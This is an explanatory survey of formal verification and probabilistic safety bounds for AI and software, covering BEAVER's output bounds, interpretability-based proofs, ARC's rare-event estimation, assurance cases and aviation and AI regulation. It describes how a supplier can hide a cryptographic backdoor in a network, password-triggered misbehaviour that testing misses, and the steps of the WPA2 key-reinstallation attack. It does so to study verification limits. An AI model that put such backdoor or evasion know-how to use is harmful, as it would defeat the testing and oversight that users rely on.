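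BEAVER next explores the most likely unfinished reply, "Sorry". If the model stops there 90% of the time, the complete reply "Sorry", which is acceptable, has a probability of 63%. The probability of an acceptable reply is then between 63% and 80%. The 17-point gap is the probability of replies that BEAVER hasn't finished exploring. The bounds are correct whenever BEAVER stops, and they get tighter the longer it runs. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that exploring the most likely unfinished reply first resolves everything above a chosen probability in the fewest possible runs of the model.

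The method works on large models because it only runs the model and reads the probabilities of the next token, without analysing the weights. Wadhwa and colleagues applied it to five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, the largest about 500 times the size of the biggest network in VNN-COMP. For each of three tasks, they used 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt "safe" if the probability of an acceptable reply was at least 90%, and "risky" otherwise.

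In the test for toxic language, BEAVER proved that 279 prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one was safe, and left 20 undecided. A method that drew random replies, given the same amount of computation, proved only 34 risky. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER found 93 risky prompts and 74 safe ones, and left 133 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

These results are better evidence of danger than of safety. A "safe" prompt may still produce an unacceptable reply one time in ten. The replies were also limited to 32 tokens, about a sentence or two. On the toxicity test, BEAVER left an average of 22% of the probability unresolved for Qwen3-30B-A3B. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, it would have to leave less than a millionth unresolved. If a model had two equally likely choices for each token, it could write 4.3 billion different replies of 32 tokens and about 10^90 different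 emails of 300 tokens.

Each bound also covers only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues tested randomly chosen prompts to draw statistical conclusions about a whole collection. In the privacy test, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the collection were risky for every model, meaning the model revealed a real email address from a leaked set more than 10% of the time. This figure helps compare models, but it may not reflect the risk from an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random.

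The researchers also used BEAVER to check whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its answer. They examined cases in which two reasoning models had drafted code in their reasoning that passed the security rules. BEAVER proved that the final answer was risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. An engineer who read only the reasoning would have missed these violations.

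Nazeri and colleagues (2026) give only a lower bound on the probability of harmful output, so their method can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to text generation, with properties written in a probabilistic temporal logic.

### Proofs built from explanations

A proof that covers all prompts at once would probably have to use the method the network has learned, as the stopping proof uses the equation of motion. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out such methods from a network's weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) bases its proofs on a method worked out in this way.

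Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 50 and 47, the network gives 50 about 40 times as much weight as 47 and usually outputs 50.

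The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers in an input hardly matters, and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation of how the network works and check less. The table shows the average results.

| Type of proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
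|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Across 102 kinds of proof, shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds. A wrong or vague explanation will produce a poor bound, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to test explanations.

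In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and for 45% of the networks it established an accuracy of at least 95%. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network were too incomplete to give a useful bound.

Gross and colleagues identify a serious problem for larger networks. Every explanation leaves out small, apparently random parts of the network, and a proof must hold even if these parts combine in the worst possible way. If 100 small errors each add or subtract 1 at random, their total is typically about 10, but the worst case is 100. If the ratio between the worst case and the typical case grows tenfold with each layer, it reaches 10,000 after four layers. The bound can then be useless even though the network almost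 always works.

Explanations themselves are also hard to find. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, presented *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the second-largest number in a list. For one with ten parameters and two inputs, its researchers calculated from the weights that the network errs about once in 13,000 cases, which closely matches its measured error rate. They more or less understand one with 32 parameters. They could not fully explain the next one they studied closely, which has 432 parameters and reads ten numbers. They worked out that some of its neurons keep track of the largest number so far, but most of the others have too many connections to untangle.

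That network's task is trivial for a language model with billions of times as many parameters. In the abstract of the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such tiny networks as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC responds by giving up worst-case proofs and calculating the most likely value from the network's structure. If the 100 random errors show no sign of being related, its methods would treat them as independent and estimate a total of about 10. Such an estimate can be wrong, but a better explanation should correct it, for example one that accounts for the errors always having the same sign.

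Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how knowing what causes a rare catastrophe could make its probability easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. All three occur with probability 10^−18, so a tester would need about 10^18 samples to see one catastrophe. Someone who knows about the three events can estimate each separately, with about three million samples in total. But if the events always happen together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A heuristic estimate may assume independence, which a proof would have to establish.

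The first tests of this approach on language models were disappointing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often transformers with one, two and four layers would choose a particular token as their next output, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They first ran more than four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

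One method, based on ARC's ideas, split the network's internal vector into two parts and treated them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other method, importance sampling, searched for inputs likely to produce the token and then corrected for having favoured them. If it tried an input 1,000 times as often as normal, it counted each success as a thousandth of a success. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling generally did better.

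Wu and Hilton remained interested in the losing approach because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the bad output. If a model misbehaves only after seeing a secret password, the search may never find the password, and the estimated probability will then be zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues the work with a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in 100 million, for example, can be the product of eight probabilities of one in ten. The estimates take less computation this way, but they are still not guarantees.

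According to a summary of the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC moved to simpler networks with random weights after the tests on language models. It also adopted a clearer goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method that reasons from the network's structure can estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The method may use a written explanation of the network, which can be as long as the network and need not make sense to a person.

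A single ReLU shows how such a method can be more efficient than random sampling. If the ReLU's input follows a standard bell curve, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Random sampling would typically need about 340,000 samples to get within 0.001 of that. For a whole network, ARC's method calculates the averages of the numbers in each layer, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve, then uses these results to calculate the same quantities for the next layer.

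Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was greater for rarer events. They also proved that sampling needs more computation than the method by a factor proportional to the network's width, given a fixed number of layers, certain activation functions and a sufficiently small target error.

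This is a clear success, but the networks were untrained. Their weights were random, so there was no reason to expect the numbers in each layer to be connected in the ways that break a presumption of independence, whereas training creates such connections. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the trained network with 432 parameters. In late 2025 it had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

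ARC's June 2026 account lists other missing parts. Its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn a network's learned structure into a better estimate. They also need a way to handle real inputs. They can't deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it about homework, for example, so they would have to measure this. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for over a year, became sceptical of the plan and describes its main difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC has since opened part of the problem to outsiders through a contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

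Even a reliable estimate would be weaker than the bounds on the robot's brakes, because there would be no proved limit on its error. But a developer would still learn much more from an estimate that a catastrophe has a probability of about one in a billion than from a million tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What theory rules out

Rice's theorem, which people sometimes cite as evidence that nobody can verify AI, was published in 1953. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This is because, for any program Q, someone could write an agent that runs Q and then sends a forbidden message if Q finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such agents send the message could also tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in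 1936.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent a proof about one particular program, such as the proof for the seL4 kernel. A language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its prompts and replies has finitely many inputs and outputs. An algorithm could in principle check them all, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required. The theorem matters more for agents with unlimited memory and running time, but a designer can still refuse to run any agent that comes without a proof. This policy will reject some safe agents, just as a shield blocks some safe actions.

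Cryptography also limits what testing can reveal. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how a dishonest company could plant a backdoor in a network it trains for a customer. In one construction, the company adds a check for a digital signature. The network behaves normally unless tiny changes to the input contain a valid signature, in which case it gives the output the company wants. Without the company's secret key, nobody can feasibly find such an input by testing.

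A customer who examined the weights might notice the signature check. But for certain simple networks built from random features, the researchers hid the backdoor in the choice of random numbers. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can then distinguish the tampered network from an untampered one, even with access to all the weights and training data.

A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network as free of backdoors. If a fast, sound verifier could certify a substantial share of the honest networks of this kind, people could use it to tell honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Any fast, sound verifier that sees only the finished network and its training data must therefore fail to certify almost all of these honest networks.

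The argument doesn't apply to a developer who controls the training and produces a certificate along the way, and ARC's plan relies on this difference. ARC wrote in its June 2026 account that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. Analysing a network's weights after someone had scrambled them like this would be hopeless, so ARC wants to record structure as training creates it. For properties that a gate can enforce, such as the warehouse robot's battery rule, the designer doesn't have to find the backdoor.

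### Would a better theorem prover help?

AI systems have recently proved the Riemann hypothesis and written machine-checked proofs about widely used software, which raises the question of whether they could also write such proofs about language models.

AI systems could help with size. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show that a proof no longer has to be short enough for a person to write. AI systems can also improve the verifiers, as the second-place finisher in the 2026 competition shows. But a proof with only one line for each parameter of a trillion-parameter model would be over 5,000 times as long as all the proofs for those libraries combined. Some true statements about networks probably have no proof of manageable length, however good the prover is.

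A more immediate problem is that many of the desired theorems are false. If a model sometimes answers a dangerous request after a jailbreak, nobody can prove that it never does. Programmers had this problem with the 123 libraries too, but they could often add a missing check and try the proof again. A developer can't fix a language model by changing one line, and further training may remove the jailbreak that the prover found but leave others.

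A theorem prover helps less with the missing definitions. The Riemann hypothesis has had a precise statement since 1859, so mathematicians know what a proof must establish, but "honest" has no such statement. AI systems can suggest formal definitions of it, look for cases where each definition gives the wrong answer, and write oracles that make fewer mistakes, but people still have to decide whether the result matches what they meant.

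The effect on the search for explanations is the hardest to predict. ARC's programme assumes that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason, and AI systems doing research quickly and in large numbers might find reasons that people have missed. The networks in AlgZoo would be a good test, since an AI that can't explain a network with 432 parameters is unlikely to explain one with a trillion. But some facts may have no structural reason. ARC gives the example of a function that depends on only ten of its input bits and outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The only way to find this percentage is to check every combination. That is easy for ten bits, but if a model's safety depended on 100 bits in the same arbitrary way, a prover would have to check about 10^30 cases.

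Developers could avoid such networks by using AI to search for a model and its proof together. This would extend certified training beyond small image networks, but ARIA dropped its main project on this approach before choosing a team.

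## Judging a claim that a system has been verified

A supplier who calls a delivery robot "formally verified" may have proved one theorem about its brakes or checked every instruction of its control program. An assessor working for the warehouse manager can find out which by asking six questions:

1. Which artefact did the supplier verify: a design, a hand-written model, the source code or the compiled program?
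2. Which specification does it satisfy?
3. Which environment model does the proof use?
4. What is in the trusted base?
5. Which program checked the proof?
6. Is the verified version the one now running on the robot?

The order matters, since even a flawless checker can't make a theorem about the wrong program useful.

### Bugs around a correct proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each stores data on several servers, which follow a protocol to keep their copies consistent. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols but 16 elsewhere: 11 in the layer that connects the proved code to the network, disk and memory, two in specifications and three in verification tools.

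Users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Those systems have far more features and users, so the totals aren't comparable, but the result still suggests that the proofs kept bugs out of the parts they covered.

One Verdi bug arose because the verified code differed from the program that ran. The developers proved properties of functions written in Rocq (called Coq at the time), then automatically translated the functions into OCaml. One function listed the requests that a server had missed while offline. In Rocq, this function can call itself any number of times, but on a real computer each call uses memory. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server trying to bring it up to date.

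The gap can be wider when somebody writes the model separately from the code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 describe the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. This led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but point out that any proof about such a model applies to the AI's interpretation of the code, which may leave out an error path. Antithesis, which sells software testing, makes the same point in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* about programmers who implement a verified design by hand.

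IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to recognise duplicate requests. Clients normally resend a request if the reply gets lost, so a server that doesn't recognise duplicates could place a purchasing agent's order twice. IronFleet did check for duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation. The developers already knew about the omission. A company that received a duplicate order would probably consider it a bug, but the developers didn't, because their definition of correctness did not include carrying out each request exactly once.

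### The Wi-Fi handshake

Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message once, but its servers communicated over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a user posted a request and another user replied. A duplicated message then restored an older value, so a third user saw the reply but not the request.

A similar mismatch affected almost every Wi-Fi device. When a phone joins a network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. It then encrypts each packet with secret numbers computed from the key and a packet counter. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that researchers had proved both that the key stays secret and that the encryption is secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack in more than a decade. Vanhoef's attack works as follows:

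1. The access point sends the third message. The phone installs the key, sets its packet counter to the starting value and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.
4. The phone encrypts its next packets with secret numbers it has already used.

Suppose the phone hides the number 37 by adding the secret number 52, and sends 89. If it adds 52 again to hide the next number and sends 64, an attacker who can guess 37 can work out 52 and then the second number, 12.

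Both theorems are still true. The attacker never learns the key, and the encryption is secure as long as the counter doesn't repeat under the same key. But nobody had proved that the handshake prevents such repeats. The handshake was part of the encryption's environment, and the environment model described it incorrectly.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, presented the first formal model detailed enough to reveal the key-reinstallation attack on WPA2. The model combines the handshakes, a sleep mode and the encryption from a Wi-Fi standard of more than 3,000 pages, and it lets the attacker exploit repeated counters. The attack appears in the model when the countermeasures are left out, and the researchers proved that the keys stay secret when they are included. A robot's parts also need to be checked together, so an assessor who receives separate proofs for its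 planner and brakes should ask who proved that each part guarantees what the other assumes.

### The trusted base, the checker and the deployed version

The connecting layers in the three systems had only a few hundred lines each, but they contained 11 bugs, nine of which could make a server crash or hang. Verdi's code treated each read from the network as a whole request, so it crashed when a request arrived in two pieces. It also used line breaks to separate commands. If a client put a line break inside a piece of data, the server would treat the rest as a new command. A warehouse robot with this bug might carry out an instruction hidden in a delivery note.

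IronFleet's build tool could approve any program, even one that asserted something false, if the prover inside its verifier crashed. The verifier's report would give the number of errors found, which could be zero, before noting the crash, but the build tool stopped reading after the number. Fonseca and colleagues discovered this because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made it crash. An assessor can catch such faults by running the verification tools on a few false theorems, using the same computer that builds the product.

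A proof about a robot's software covers only the version that was verified. In late July 2012, technicians at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, installed new software on seven of eight servers. On August 1, old code on the eighth sent millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Nobody had formally verified the software, but a proof about the new version would not have covered the eighth server. An assessor can check whether a robot runs the verified version by comparing digital fingerprints of the installed program, its settings and its network weights with those of the verified version.

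### Combining a proof with doubt about its assumptions

After asking these questions, the assessor will usually still have some doubts. Let p be the failure probability proved under the assumptions, q the probability that at least one assumption is false, and h the probability of failure in that case. Then

P(failure) ≤ p + q·h.

Suppose a theorem limits the chance of a collision in a year to one in a billion, but the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is false. The theorem doesn't cover that case, so a collision could then be certain, and the overall bound is about 1%. Halving the chance of a false assumption would roughly halve this bound, while improving the theorem's limit to one in a trillion would barely change it.

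If the supplier has overstated the strength of the brakes, every robot of that model is affected. This 1% therefore does not mean that one robot in 100 will have a collision, and buying more robots doesn't spread the risk. The 1% is a judgement, and for a new system it may be optimistic. Fonseca and colleagues found at least one bug in each of the three systems they examined.

A safeguard that limits harm when the assumption fails can improve the bound. If a soft bumper prevents serious injury in 999 of 1,000 collisions, the bound on serious injury falls to about one in 100,000. But the bumper has to work when the assumption is false. If the supplier understated the robot's weight, the padding may also be too thin.

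Testing helps because it would probably expose a false assumption that often causes accidents. Suppose an assumption has probability q of being false and, if false, would make each delivery fail with probability f. After T deliveries without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is about q·f·(1 − f)^T. This chance is highest when f is about 1/T, because a larger f makes a clean record less likely and a smaller f makes the next failure less likely. The chance is therefore at most about q/(2.7T). With q = 1% and 5,000 clean deliveries, that is about one in 1.4 million. The test alone would support only a bound of about one in 1,700 on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

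The same test gives much less assurance about a long period of use. If the robot makes 36,500 deliveries in the following year, the chance of at least one failure can still be about 0.7%. A flaw that causes an accident once in 17,000 deliveries would probably cause none during the test and at least one during the year. Testing the robot for 5,000 deliveries on a dry floor also provides no evidence about its safety on a wet one.

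Testers can save effort by not testing the proved parts. Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit tests the connecting layer, the specification and the verification tools, and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It does this by duplicating network messages, interrupting disk writes and giving the verifier incorrect programs.

**Monitoring** reduces h. If a monitor detects the false assumption early enough to prevent a collision in 99% of cases, the overall bound falls from 1% to about one in 10,000. But engineers can monitor only assumptions they have thought of, and nobody was monitoring whether phones installed the same Wi-Fi key twice.

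**Redundancy** can help even more. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that if one of two channels may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in use, engineers can multiply the chance that it is imperfect by the other channel's failure rate. Suppose a robot's planner fails to avoid an obstacle in one encounter in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that its verified emergency brake is imperfect. The chance that both fail in an encounter is then at most one in a million. Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two obstacle detectors, because both may miss the same worker in dark clothing. But whether the brake is perfect does not depend on which obstacle the robot meets, so a difficult encounter can't raise both numbers. The assessor's doubts about the two channels must also be unrelated. If both channels rely on one laser scanner, a misjudgement about the scanner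 could make both estimates too low.

### The assurance case

An assurance case brings these different kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the robot, the top claim might be "This robot is acceptably safe for carrying parcels in this warehouse at up to 2 m/s." The supplier divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence that somebody can examine:

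| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The stopping rule prevents contact with stationary obstacles | Machine-checked theorem |
| The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² | Brake tests on this floor, repeated monthly |
| The scanner does not overstate distances by more than 10 cm | Calibration records and site trials |
| The robot runs the verified program | Comparison of digital fingerprints |
| The rule covers the collisions the manager cares about | Review of example runs with staff |

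The theorem directly supports only the first claim. The next three claims are the theorem's assumptions, which need their own evidence. The last claim is that the specification is adequate, which no theorem can settle.

A good case also records defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and how the supplier dealt with each. For instance, the supplier may always test the brakes on Mondays while a cleaner washes the floor every Friday, so the brakes are never tested on a wet floor. The supplier could address this by keeping the robots parked until the floor dries or by using the wet-floor version of the stopping rule.

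An assurance case can fail if its writers start from the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and had missed serious fire hazards. An assessor should therefore spend more time looking for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) than checking that every claim has a document attached.

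### Aviation

Aviation authorities already accept proofs for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if they justify the method and its assumptions.

Neural networks are harder to fit into this system. Developers normally measure how much of a program their tests exercise, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

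The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) looks for evidence about the data and the learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must show that their data suit the intended conditions, test the network on independent data and put numerical bounds on how well it generalises. EASA is exploring formal analysis of neural networks as one acceptable method. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing, data quality and monitoring in service among the evidence it expects, and doesn't mention formal methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet specified which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

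EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that consultation closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

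In June, EASA (2026) also proposed guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate without a person present. The reinforcement learning guidance does not amount to approval of aircraft that keep learning in flight, because developers can train an agent in a simulator and then fix its weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and will accept none in components at levels A or B, whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

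The planned industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has similar limits. Its seventh draft, presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), excludes online learning and any use above level C. For evidence, it relies largely on requirements for data, performance and the development process. The committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed it as a draft in late October, with a target of December 31. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

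The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" systems, and will start with learned ones. It decides case by case what evidence is needed. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet its rules. The network is assigned assurance level D, the second lowest, because the pilot makes the decision.

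ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance, offers another route. It describes how to limit the behaviour of a complex function with a monitor and a backup, much as Simplex does. The main evidence concerns the monitor, the switch and the backup, so the complex function could in principle keep learning. Designers can't assume this will satisfy EASA, though. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the level required of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system.

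### Road vehicles and neural-network robustness

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around a safety case. It doesn't prescribe particular technologies, so a developer can include proofs alongside simulations, road tests and hazard analyses. The developer must also keep the case valid throughout the vehicle's life. If a car learns while driving, the developer would have to show in advance that every permitted change keeps the case valid, or reassess the car after each change.

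ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles. It also calls for an assurance argument, supported by evidence about requirements, data, design and testing, and for monitoring vehicles in service. A manufacturer can use this process to retrain a network at the factory, assess the new version and send it to customers. The process is much harder to apply when each car learns continuously, because thousands of cars could soon each have a different network.

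ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods such as solvers and abstract interpretation to prove properties of neural networks, including local robustness. It doesn't set a minimum level of robustness for every product, so "assessed under ISO/IEC 24029-2" means little until the assessor knows which property was analyzed and over what range of inputs. If the network is retrained, it needs a new analysis.

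### General-purpose AI

The main rules for general-purpose AI don't require proofs. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks. The accompanying code of practice mentions techniques that provide quantitative safety guarantees with high assurance only as one example of a possible safeguard. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and leaves the choice of methods largely to them.

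Part of the EU code covers who is responsible for this evidence. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give those responsible enough money, staff, computing power and information. An assessor with access to the code and weights could ask all six questions about any formal claim the developer makes. For a large language model, the answer to the first question would probably be a permission gate or a sandbox around the model.
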